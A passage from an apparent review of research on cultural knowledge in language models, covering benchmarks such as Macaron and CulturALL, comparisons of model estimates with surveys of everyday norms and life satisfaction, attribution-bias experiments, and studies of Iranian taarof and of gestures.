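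Elsetohy and colleagues tested 21 models. The 12 open-weight models averaged 60% on the multiple-choice questions in English and 54% in the local languages. Llama 3.1-8B, a small one, scored 54% and 43%. But three closed models that reason before answering averaged 82% in English and 81% in the local languages. The gaps were largest in Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu and the Arabic dialects. So weak local-language scores often seem to reflect poor command of the language, and this problem shrinks as models improve. However, all three closed reasoning models were versions of Google's Gemini, so other companies' models may show a larger gap.

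Marking can also lower scores in some languages. The 2026 competition counted a short answer as correct only if it matched a recorded answer, after allowing for some differences in word form. The organisers did not accept answers with a similar meaning, because a croissant and a piece of cake are similar but only one may be the usual breakfast. This matching works badly in languages where words take many forms. When one team had people mark its Persian answers, the score was 18 points higher than the automatic one. That gap is larger than most of the differences between English and the local language in the table above.

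Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturALL*, found the opposite effect of language. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44% on questions written in 14 languages and 36% on English translations of the same questions. The researchers suggest that translation loses some of the cultural context.

The design of the questions may explain the difference from Macaron. Macaron's templates generally specify the country or culture. In CulturALL, the writers left out explicit hints, so models had to infer the setting from vocabulary, institutions and other cues. A question in Vietnamese is evidence that the user lives in Vietnam, and translating it into English removes that evidence. Macaron mostly tests knowledge about a stated background, while CulturALL also tests whether a model can identify the background.

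Neither explanation accounts for the whole gap between countries. GPT-4.1 scored 80% on questions about the United States and 42% on questions about Ethiopia, all in English, so weak Amharic cannot explain the difference. Missing knowledge probably explains some of it.

### Tests designed to be hard

CulturALL contains 2,610 questions about 51 countries and regions. It places each question in a practical situation, whereas most benchmarks ask about isolated facts. One question requires a model to work out which Chinese festival falls in late August, recall what different flowers symbolise, and give suitable advice about flowers. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.48%. Without web search it scored 38%, about the same as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

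These scores are low partly by design. Lin and colleagues tried each draft question on three older models. If two or more answered it correctly, people tried to make it harder by replacing familiar places with obscure ones, removing helpful context or combining two questions into one. The researchers then removed any question that all 15 model configurations in the study got right. The 44% therefore does not show that the best model knew less than half of what a local person knows, especially as the study does not report how local people would score on the same questions.

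It is also not entirely clear whose knowledge the test contains. Native speakers wrote many of the questions, but Chinese annotators who had studied Spanish, Japanese, Korean or English were responsible for those languages. GPT-4o also turned posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, into questions about other countries. This is a good way to collect many situations, but a Chinese traveller's account of Spain may emphasise what surprises visitors rather than what Spaniards take for granted.

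In *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to test more than knowledge of facts about customs. Their benchmark, SAGE, has 4,530 items in Chinese and Spanish, based on 210 concepts that scholars consider important in each culture. Some concepts have no close equivalent in the other language. For example, the Chinese *guójiā* may correspond to the Spanish *nación* or *estado*, depending on the context, and the researchers argue that *yuan* should not simply be equated with *destino* (destiny). In 83% of the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, they included traps based on common misunderstandings between cultures.

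With no extra information, GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.41 out of 1, in Chinese. A small Llama model averaged 0.04 in Chinese and 0.03 in Spanish. Guo and colleagues see these results as evidence that models fundamentally lack the understanding needed for complex situations. The lowest scores cannot support that conclusion. About a fifth of the items are true-or-false, and guessing on those alone would earn roughly 0.10. A score of 0.04 suggests the model often failed to give a usable answer, which the scoring treated as wrong. GPT-4o's 0.41 is harder to dismiss, but the model dates from 2024.

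Other results suggest that ordinary scores can be too high. From each Macaron question, Elsetohy and colleagues made one true statement and one false one. The closed reasoning models judged both correctly in 62% of cases, and the open-weight models in only 18%. Independent guesses would get both right 25% of the time, so the open-weight models must often have given both statements the same verdict, which could not be seen from scores on single true-or-false questions.

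Questions can also be hard for reasons other than culture. Macaron's hardest questions involved counting. Models correctly answered only 38% of questions about how many of four gifts would suit a wedding, and 36% of questions about how many provinces are smaller than a given one. A model may correctly identify the suitable gifts and still miscount them. When an assistant helps someone choose a wedding present, identifying suitable gifts matters much more than counting them.

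### Trivia, stereotypes and what a score shows

Critics argue that such tests reduce culture to a list of facts about nations. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi et al., 2026) reviewed 20 cultural benchmarks from an anthropological standpoint and identified recurring problems, including treating countries as cultures and overlooking the diversity within them. Many benchmark developers acknowledge these limitations. Ousidhoum and colleagues say they restricted culture to national borders to make the work feasible, and Myung and colleagues note that the five people who answered for a country sometimes came from the same locality.

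A benchmark can reward assumptions that lead to misreadings. In Macaron's easiest template, models must infer from a friend's surname which country the friend was most likely born in. They got 93% of these questions right. But the questions leave out where the user lives, so the correct answer in the test might be a poor guess about a real friend. If a user in Toronto mentions a friend with a Greek surname, that friend may well have been born in Canada.

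Critics also want tests that require interpretation, because a question with a single agreed answer cannot easily account for what a particular person means. A benchmark could ask what the thumbs-up that Kommers and colleagues describe means in a given country and mark "contempt" as correct. But whether someone meant contempt would depend on who they were, whom they were addressing and what had just happened. They might know the local meaning and be using the gesture for something else, like Ryle's boy who practises a wink in front of a mirror.

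Standardised questions are still useful because asking the same thing about 16 places shows where a model does worse, which would be much harder to see with open-ended interpretations that differ from place to place. The broad pattern is also fairly robust to question format. In BLEnD, countries' average scores on English short-answer and multiple-choice questions had a correlation of 0.98, so the format greatly changed the scores but barely affected which countries did badly. Gaps in everyday knowledge matter even without a richer theory of culture, since a model that doesn't know what people in a country usually eat for breakfast may give bad advice there.

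High scores are less informative than low ones. Palta and Rudinger warn that their questions can reveal a bias but cannot prove that a model has none. The 98% on Ethiopia is an extreme example, but even a valid 98% would show only that a model knows many conventions. Without that knowledge, a model can interpret people correctly only by luck, but it also has to recognise when a convention applies and use it without being prompted. Models often fail to do this even when they can identify a user's background.

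Benchmarks usually record the most common answer in a country, but an inference about a person depends on how common a behaviour is among different groups there. Surveys provide some of these figures, and comparing models' estimates with them is a more direct test. For example, a model could correctly answer any benchmark question about live-in housekeepers in a country where they are ordinary. To estimate whether a user who has one is wealthy, it would also need to account for how much more common housekeepers are in wealthy households there than in others.

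## Model estimates compared with surveys of norms and life satisfaction

Surveys give an average for each society, such as how acceptable people find a behaviour or how satisfied they are with their lives, so researchers can measure how far a model's estimate is from that average. They can also check separately whether the model misjudges the size of the differences between societies and whether it misjudges which societies are higher or lower. Benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, so their scores combine these two mistakes.

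Suppose a survey asks people in four societies how appropriate it is to argue at a party, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate), and two models estimate the averages. The numbers are invented:

| | Survey average | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society W | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Society X | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Society Y | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Society Z | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
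| Size of the differences, compared with the survey | – | 40% | 100% |
| Correlation with the survey | – | 1 | 0 |

Model 1 ranks the societies correctly but estimates smaller differences between them than surveys find, a tendency called compression. Model 2 gets the size of the differences right, but its ranking of the societies is unrelated to the surveys' ranking. A model that applied one society's norms to everyone would show the most extreme compression, because its estimates would be the same for every society.

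### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, measured both mistakes. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios on the scale above. Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours, such as kissing or bargaining, with one of 10 situations, such as being in a restaurant or a public park. The researchers named a society and asked four models to estimate the average rating that people there would give. They repeated each question five times and averaged the answers.

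| Model | Size of differences between societies, compared with the survey | Average correlation across societies | Average correlation across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 | .86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 | .83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 | .83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 | .87 |

All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size, and their estimates were a poor guide to which societies were more permissive about a given scenario. Random error in the survey averages explains only a little of this. After correcting for it, Eriksson and colleagues found that the estimated differences were 47% to 54% as large as those in the surveys, and that the correlations between estimates and survey results were .26 to .40.

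The last column shows that the models were much better at judging which scenarios people in a society find more acceptable. In the average society, GPT-5's estimates were closer to the society's averages than 55% of respondents' own ratings were, and Claude Opus 4.6's were closer than 82%. The comparison favors the models, because respondents were giving their own opinions, not guessing the average. The models' success also varied widely. In the society where GPT-5 did worst, its estimates were closer than only 5% of respondents' ratings.

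The models exaggerated the differences between scenarios within each society, so a tendency to give middling numbers doesn't fully explain why they understated the differences between societies. The models seem to estimate well what people approve of in general, but they adjust those estimates too little for a particular society, and often in the wrong direction.

### Why stretching the estimates would not help

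If the estimated differences are half the right size, doubling them might seem an easy correction. But a forecaster who doesn't know which societies are strict should keep its estimates close together. Let k be the spread of the estimates divided by the true spread, and r their correlation with the truth. If the estimates are right on average, their squared error is

1 + k² − 2rk

times the squared error of giving every society the same average answer. With GPT-5's figures (k = 0.49 and r = 0.27), this comes to 0.98, so knowing the society's name improved its estimates by only about 2%. Stretching the estimates to the full measured spread (k = 1) would raise the figure to 1.46. The lowest possible error, 0.93, occurs when k equals r, which would mean compressing the estimates even more. This is a rough calculation, because it treats averages over 150 scenarios as if they applied to each one.

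The weak correlations are therefore the more serious problem, and some compression is sensible given them. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lack information about the societies or have it but fail to turn it into accurate estimates.

### Better estimates for kissing than for talking

The correlations varied widely around these averages, depending on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was .62 for kissing, .58 for flirting and .42 for cursing, but only .12 for bargaining, .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other three models.

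Survey respondents also said why someone would disapprove of a behaviour, for example because it was vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. The models did better on behaviours that more people called vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies disagreed about each scenario. The researchers noticed this pattern with GPT-5, registered both it and compression as predictions, and then confirmed both in the three other models.

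Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in what is considered vulgar. This seems plausible because a travel guide is more likely to warn visitors about kissing in public than about talking. The explanation remains tentative, since it rests on only 15 behaviours. Still, a model's good answer about public affection in a country is weak evidence that it can judge a user's account of haggling there.

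### Richer countries, local languages and no country at all

Errors were smaller for more developed societies, with correlations between −.52 and −.77 depending on the model. More training text about rich countries could explain this, but so could differences in the survey ratings. More developed societies tended to have less unusual norms, and their ratings varied more between scenarios. The models gave widely spread ratings for every society, which matched the pattern in more developed ones. When Eriksson and colleagues accounted for these two properties, most of the link with development disappeared, and for some models all of it did. Because the spread of ratings is closely related to development, the analysis cannot fully separate their effects.

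The researchers also asked the models about 16 societies in the language of each society's survey. The correlations rose by .04 to .12, and the estimated differences grew. For Claude Opus 4.6, these differences grew from 41% to 82% of the measured size, but the correlation rose only from .24 to .29, so most of the extra variation was inaccurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful check because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the surveyed differences between the two, whether asked in English or Arabic.

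Rewording the task made little difference either. When the researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in a society, or used a scale from 0 to 100, the estimated differences were still only 41% to 55% as large as the measured differences.

They then asked the models for ratings without mentioning any society (the no-country prompt). Three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States a very close second. But the answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. The United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 surveyed societies, depending on the model.

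On everyday norms, the models default to their own picture of America, which may not suit Americans very well. Each model's default was also only 0.19 to 0.30 points from the average of its estimates for all 90 societies, on a scale spanning five points. Audits of other defaults, such as which country a model assumes, test different kinds of answers.

### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) compares models' estimates of individuals' life satisfaction with what those people reported in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of values and attitudes. The study used 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. For each person, a model received a profile that included their country, income, health, education and beliefs, and estimated how satisfied they were with their life.

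The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and most were small even then.

On the survey's scale from 1 to 10, the average error was 1.57 for GPT and Llama and 1.80 for Gemma. A standard regression had an average error of 1.37, but the researchers fitted it to the real answers of 80% of the people before testing it on the rest, while the models received no such examples. Gemma's estimates were about a point too low on average, which probably explains much of its extra error. The researchers also asked the models to answer from 0 to 10 instead of 1 to 10, which may have added slightly to their errors.

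The models underestimated how much life satisfaction differs between countries after accounting for income, health and other circumstances. Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured these country effects relative to the United States. The effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points in the survey, but mostly lay between −0.5 and +0.5 in the models' estimates, and Llama's lay within 0.2 of zero. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were unusually satisfied for their circumstances, but the models gave their countries effects near zero or below it. The models placed Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, which had the lowest effects in the survey, only modestly below average.

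Every profile named the country, so the models did not simply assume the wrong one. Caution is also a weaker explanation here than it was for everyday norms. National averages of life satisfaction have been public for decades, so a well-informed forecaster would have less reason to keep estimates for different countries close together.

The models also understated how much the link between income and satisfaction varies between countries. In the survey, a higher income went with a larger gain in satisfaction in less developed countries than in more developed ones. All four models estimated almost the same gain in both groups, which was too small for the less developed countries and too large for the more developed ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute the models' errors partly to training text from rich countries. But a model that applied rich countries' figures to everyone would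 have been accurate for rich countries, so these estimates look more like the result of applying one blended rule everywhere.

The models also made errors about people in general, giving too little weight to how free people felt and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three of the four predicted that education would strongly raise satisfaction, but in the survey it made little difference once income, work and marital status were taken into account.

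### Unicorns and supplied findings

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that models judge what affects satisfaction by similar wording. To test this, they invented characteristics that could have no real effect, such as listening to unicorn voices every day and having a dinosaur companion. They gave models fake research papers that linked the first to higher satisfaction and the second to lower. They then asked the models about people with characteristics that the papers did not mention and whose wording fell between the two, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

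The estimates from GPT, Gemma and Llama changed gradually across the series. The trend reversed when the researchers swapped the papers' conclusions, and papers on unrelated topics produced no trend. Claude's estimates moved in the same direction as the other models' estimates, but too slightly to rule out chance.

The experiment shows that models extend a finding to things described in similar words, but this is not enough to support the researchers' conclusion that the models rely on similarity of language and lack conceptual understanding. A person who believed the unicorn paper might also guess that messages from mythical beings are good for you, since nothing else in the prompt would help them decide. Generalizing from similar wording could still cause cultural misreadings if a model has learned what being unemployed or living with one's parents means in one society and is then given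 a profile from another that uses the same words.

Claude initially estimated that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied with their lives as Americans in similar circumstances, or more satisfied. When the researchers told it, correctly, that Sub-Saharan African countries tend to report lower average satisfaction, its estimates for all four countries fell below the American level but were still too high. Its estimates for Latin American and other countries also changed, even though the statement did not mention them.

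### Results from newer models

A study by one of the same researchers, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026), tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 93,901 people in 66 countries. All six slightly overestimated how much satisfaction rises with income, but correctly estimated that satisfaction varies more among poorer people than among richer ones.

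But among people with similar incomes, the spread of the models' estimates was 24% to 60% smaller than the real spread. Two people with identical profiles may differ by several points, and a model that gives its single best guess will tend to give both the same number. Regressions fitted to the survey data had too small a spread for the same reason. This error is therefore not necessarily cultural, and it is separate from compression between societies.

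Powdthavee did not repeat the comparison of country effects, so the study does not show whether newer models still understate them. It also did not compare the effect of income in rich and poor countries, so the evidence for both results still comes from the older models.

Models do better on some questions when researchers supply local data. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked models what people in 125 countries believe about their compatriots' willingness to give 1% of their income to fight climate change. People almost everywhere underestimate this willingness. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates of these beliefs were off by 7.6 percentage points when it was given only the country's name, but by about five points, as accurate as a regression, when it was given figures on each country's economy, population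 and actual willingness to give.

Attaching the wrong country's name to the figures barely changed the errors, so the models were mostly reasoning from the data they received. Even with that data, they were less accurate for poorer and less connected countries. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude's estimates of how far people underestimate each other correlated at .77 with the survey, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimates correlated at only .15.

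### Broad values

Models are better at estimating a country's general values than its everyday norms. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four 2026 models to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey. They used a map that reduces the answers to two scores. One score runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on tolerance and self-expression.

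On average, the models placed countries 0.15 to 0.24 units from their surveyed positions. Placing every country at the centre of the map would have given an average error of 0.40, so naming the country helped far more than it did with everyday norms. The estimated differences between countries were also closer to their real size. Across four models and two scores, Daryani and colleagues found clear compression in only three of eight cases. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the strongest compression, estimating differences in traditional and secular values at 65% of their real size.

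The two studies used different measures, which may explain part of the contrast. A position on the map combines ten questions, so errors on individual questions can cancel out. A model can also get most of the map right from rough information about how religious and how rich each country is. That information probably helps in predicting norms about kissing, but it is little help in predicting where people mind someone reading a newspaper.

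Four of the five countries that the models placed least accurately were in East and Southeast Asia: Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The models placed Iran most accurately. Plenty of text is available in most of the languages of the countries with large errors, so the amount of text cannot fully explain those errors.

The models' estimates for a country also tended to be out of date. When Daryani and colleagues did not specify a year, the answers best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. In countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically estimated only 45% to 68% of the change. Eriksson and colleagues found that models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed over 20 years. When the researchers excluded scenarios about headphones, only Gemini's estimates clearly correlated with the measured changes.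 A model can therefore misjudge a user by applying outdated norms from the user's own society.

Earlier studies of values mostly examined how models answer on their own behalf. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) found that five GPT models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling GPT-4 and its immediate successors to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's survey results in 71% to 81% of cases. For some countries, it made the match worse. GPT-4o's default answers were very close to Finland's results, but its answers as a Finn were far from them.

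Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used a different questionnaire and found a similar result for France. When told to answer as French people, all eight models they tested gave answers closer to those of Americans. The study covered only six countries, so it is unclear how common this is.

The exact positions that such studies assign to models deserve little trust. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, told 12 models to answer as a human being and varied the tone of the instructions. Switching from a neutral tone to a friendly or combative one moved one model by 2.4 units on a map like the one Tao and colleagues used, a shift comparable to the distance between some countries. For 42% of model-question pairs, rewording and chance together produced more variation than the differences between models did. The models still leaned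 towards self-expression overall, so the broad Western tilt is more reliable than any claim that a model resembles a specific country.

### Limits of the surveys

On average, 70% of each sample in the norms survey were students, and the average age was 28, so the respondents were not typical of their societies. To test whether this explained the weak correlations, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general. The correlation with students' ratings was .30, compared with .28 for the general question, so asking about the wrong group was not the main problem. They also report that students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, but this is limited reassurance because most of the people in those samples were students.

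The samples' answers about belief in God, gender equality and freedom of choice correlated at .73 to .85 with those from nationally representative surveys, so the samples probably capture many real differences between societies. But no one has checked the answers to the 150 scenarios against a representative survey.

People in different societies may also use answer scales differently. If people in one society readily choose the ends of a scale and people in another avoid them, their averages will differ even if their opinions do not. A model that did not account for this would appear to understate real cultural differences when it was only failing to predict how people fill in questionnaires. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey, raises the wider question of whether surveys can accurately compare values across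 cultures. Scale habits are unlikely to explain everything in the norms study, since the scale and respondents were the same throughout and the models still did much better on some behaviours than on others.

The survey data occasionally look wrong. Powdthavee noticed that many Iraqis in the World Values Survey had given nearly the same number for their income group as for their life satisfaction, and left Iraq out of the main comparison between countries. Iraq was also one of the countries whose low satisfaction the older models had failed to predict, and errors in the survey data may partly explain that failure.

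Even an accurate average is a poor guide to any one person. The regression in the life satisfaction study used more than 40 facts about each person, including their country, and was still off by 1.37 points on average. The models made their largest errors on people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, the people an assistant would have most reason to notice. Experiments on depression symptoms examine that problem more directly.

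## Experiments on reading motives and intentions

Surveys record what people approve of and how satisfied they are, but understanding someone usually means knowing why they did something. People in different societies tend to explain actions differently. In the 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Joan Miller asked children and adults in Chicago and in Mysore, in southern India, to explain things that people they knew had done. American adults referred more to character than Indian adults did, and less to the person's role and circumstances. Eight-year-olds in the two cities differed little, which suggests that people acquire these habits as they grow up.

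In 1994, Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng found a similar difference in how an English-language and a Chinese-language newspaper covered two mass shootings in the United States, one by a Chinese student and one by an American postal worker. The English-language reports put more weight on the killers' character, and the Chinese-language reports put more on their circumstances.

Later research made the contrast less sharp. People in East Asia also explain behaviour by character, but they seem to adjust more when the situation offers an obvious explanation. They are also more likely than Americans to hold a group responsible for something, rather than one of its members.

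AI models learn from explanations like these, and they can misread people in at least three ways. A model may attribute the wrong motive, for example by calling an employee lazy when the trains were not running. It may miss an indirect meaning and take a polite offer literally. Or it may judge by nationality, attributing the same exam result to talent in one candidate and luck in another because of where they come from. A parochial prior can easily cause the first two errors, because the model applies one society's conventions to everyone. The third is nearly the opposite, because the model treats people differently when their nationality should not matter.

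### Explanations in Chinese and English

If models pick up habits of explanation from text, they might explain behaviour differently in different languages. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and English. Its answers in Chinese were more interdependent, with more emphasis on relationships and groups, and more holistic, with more attention to context. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Lu works. One task used 12 short stories to test whether models explained behaviour by character or by circumstances.

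In *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) doubted that the result would hold for other models and other stories. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote 30 new stories and tested eight models on them. They found no overall effect of language on how the models explained behaviour. But three of the eight models answered differently in the two languages, and two of those three were versions of GPT and ERNIE, the models that Lu and colleagues had studied. The replication is therefore stronger evidence against a general claim about language models than against the original finding.

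Sun and Wang also told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person", which may have hidden an effect of language. A question in Chinese is a cue to the user's background, but it adds little if the prompt has already specified whose point of view to take.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, used a single story about an employee, Z, who keeps arriving late for work. (Kaiping Peng, who co-wrote the newspaper study, is one of the researchers.) GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 rated ten possible reasons, 100 times each in each language:

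| Average rating of the reasons, from 1 to 7 | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to do with the individual | 4.68 | 4.74 |
| Reasons to do with the group | 3.05 | 2.93 |

The differences between languages are in the same direction as those in the human studies, but they are tiny. For individual reasons, only ERNIE's ratings clearly changed with the language. In both languages, the models rated individual reasons more than 1.6 points above collective ones. Every run used the same story, so the 400 sets of ratings show precisely how two models explain Z's lateness, but not how they explain behaviour in general.

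Hu and colleagues also compared the models on seven other tasks and found that neither the prompt's language nor the developer's country reliably predicted the answers. For example, GPT-4o was more likely than ERNIE to pair a seagull with the sky instead of a dog, although psychologists associate pairing by relationship with East Asia. They conclude that models have a "machine culture" of their own. It seems safer to conclude only that asking in Chinese does not reliably make a model explain behaviour as Chinese people would.

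None of these experiments can show that a model attributed the wrong motive, because the stories leave open why Z was late. Explaining the lateness by Z's circumstances may be more typical of China, but that explanation would still be wrong if Z disliked getting up.

### Credit and blame by nationality

In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) varied the person whose behaviour a model had to explain, whereas Miller compared the people doing the explaining. They wrote 400 templates in which someone succeeds or fails, such as Wei, "a Chinese", winning a national mathematics competition. They changed the person's name and their nationality, race or religion, covering 15 nationalities and both men and women. The model had to attribute each outcome to effort, ability, luck or the difficulty of the task.

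Raj and colleagues summarized the probabilities that a model gave to the four answers in a single number:

d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

If a model attributes a success 50% to effort, 20% to ability, 20% to an easy task and 10% to luck, d is 0.4. A high d means that the model attributes the success or failure mainly to the person.

The experiment used Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Aya, the smallest, mostly chose difficulty and luck as explanations, while the other two chose effort most often. The explanations also varied with nationality, and the models often attributed failures to the person when that person was Russian, French, German, Japanese or Korean.

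The explanations changed again when a second person had the same success or failure. All three models then put more of the blame for failure on the person. Qwen, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, tended to attribute the successes of East Asians to outside causes, so a model's origin does not guarantee a favourable view of people from the same region. *Same child, different risk* similarly reports that three Chinese models linked childhood obesity risk to race in much the same way as Western models did.

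Raj and colleagues conclude that models give marginalized groups less credit for success and more blame for failure. Their nationality results do not fit this well, since Germans and the French are hardly marginal in models' training text. The models also explained white men's outcomes mostly by external causes, which would deny them credit for success but spare them blame for failure. The experiment better supports the weaker claim that a name and a nationality can change how a model explains an otherwise identical event, in directions that vary between models.

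These questions have no correct answer either. A single sentence about a failed exam does not reveal how hard the exam was, and a model that could answer freely might point this out. But the comparison is informative even if the model is not wrong about any particular person. If it attributes Anna's failure to laziness and Amina's to bad luck, and only their names and nationalities differ, it is relying on an assumption about the group.

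### Taarof and offers that people do not mean literally

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say "Be my guest this time." An Iranian passenger would recognize the offer as *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness, and insist on paying, but a visitor might thank the driver and get out. Under taarof, people repeat offers that others have refused, decline gifts they intend to accept, and play down compliments.

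The formula from the start of this reference shows why the same words are weaker evidence of generosity in Iran. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of drivers want to give a free ride and that all of them offer one. If 80% of the other drivers also offer one out of politeness, only 6% of offers are sincere, compared with 84% if just 1% of the others do. Insisting on paying is a good response where polite offers are customary, because a driver who means it can refuse the money again.

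*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) turns such situations into 450 role-play scenarios. Each one describes a place in Iran, gives the model a role such as employee or guest, and ends with a remark to which the model must reply. Good manners require taarof in 70% of the scenarios. In the rest, it would be out of place. For example, when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting, the chief executive would cause offence by declining it. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge whether each reply met the expectation they had written down, and its judgments agreed with those of human judges on 94% of a sample of 50.

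The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3-8B and Dorna, a version of Llama with extra training on Persian text. Three groups of 11 people also answered 30 of the scenarios:

| Who answered | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers, with a family connection to Persian | 60.0% | 87.3% |
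| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models, asked in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people with no connection to Iran. They did well when directness was right and badly when it was not, as would anyone who was always friendly and direct. Ordinary politeness was not enough to meet Iranian expectations when taarof was called for. A standard politeness classifier rated 84% of Llama's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42% of its replies met those expectations in situations that called for taarof.

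All the models did better when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. DeepSeek's score on the taarof scenarios rose from 37% to 69%, GPT-4o's rose by 33 points and Claude's by 25. Yet deleting "in Iran" from the English version barely affected these three models. For them, the language of the conversation was a much stronger cultural cue than naming the country. They apparently had some relevant knowledge that naming Iran in an English prompt did not bring out.

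In about 44% of these scenarios, the model had to begin the ritual itself, for example by making a request indirectly. A model can fail at this without misunderstanding anyone. Only the remaining scenarios, in which the other person had already offered, invited or insisted, test whether a model knows what someone else meant.

#### Wrong motives and right answers

Someone who misses what a speaker means can also misjudge the speaker's motive. In one scenario, a guest has already refused chocolate a couple of times, and the host says they won't take no for an answer. The host is being hospitable, and a polite guest takes a piece. One non-Iranian participant understood the words but mistook the hospitality for aggression, and replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

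The models sometimes gave an acceptable reply for a bad reason. When a woman offered to pay for a restaurant meal, GPT-4o declined, saying that by custom the man pays. Declining was correct, but under taarof a friend should insist on paying whatever the other person's gender. In another case, GPT-4o had not been told it was a man, but it refused a female colleague's offer of some lunch, saying that men and women in Iran should not share food.

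GPT-4o met the expectation in 44% of scenarios when the user was a woman and 31% when the user was a man, and Claude showed a similar gap. Iranians may use more taarof with women, so some difference could be realistic. But the explanations suggest that part of the higher score came from stereotypes about Iran. A benchmark that scores only the reply would count replies based on those stereotypes as cultural knowledge.

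#### Teaching a model taarof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues used 345 scenarios to train Llama 3 and kept the other 105 to test it. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good replies, and direct preference optimization trains it on pairs of better and worse ones. The researchers also tried putting 12 examples in the prompt instead of training the model.

| Version of Llama 3 | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
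|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 63% |
| With 12 examples in the prompt | 58% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59% | 78% |
| After direct preference optimization | 79% | 70% |

The best version scored close to the native speakers, though their score came from a different selection of scenarios. It also did slightly better when taarof was out of place, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. However, that part of the test had fewer than 30 scenarios.

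These gains may be partly specific to the benchmark, because GPT-4 both supplied many of the training examples and judged the replies, and the test covered the same kinds of situation as the training. The experiment shows that a small model can learn a well-documented custom from a few hundred examples, but not that the model would then handle a Chinese or Japanese ritual of refusal any better.

### Gestures with an American meaning

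The same problem can also arise in reverse, when someone knows what they want to express and must choose a behaviour to express it. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of 25 gestures across 85 countries. Five people from the relevant part of the world assessed each combination of gesture and country. Crossed fingers, for example, are a wish for good luck in the United States but can be offensive in Vietnam, especially to women.

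Ten of the gestures have a harmless or friendly meaning in the United States. For each, the researchers gave AI systems that meaning and the name of a country where the gesture is offensive. They counted an error when a system produced or approved the gesture.

| Type of system | Example of the task | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image generators | Draw a person using a gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam | 84.1% for DALL-E 3, 60.5% for Imagen 3 |
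| Language models | Name the gesture used to wish someone luck in Vietnam | 19.0% for Gemma-2B to 69.0% for Llama 3.1-8B |
| Models that read images | Say whether the gesture in a photograph can be used to wish someone luck in Vietnam | 12.9% for Phi-3 Vision to 90.5% for two others |

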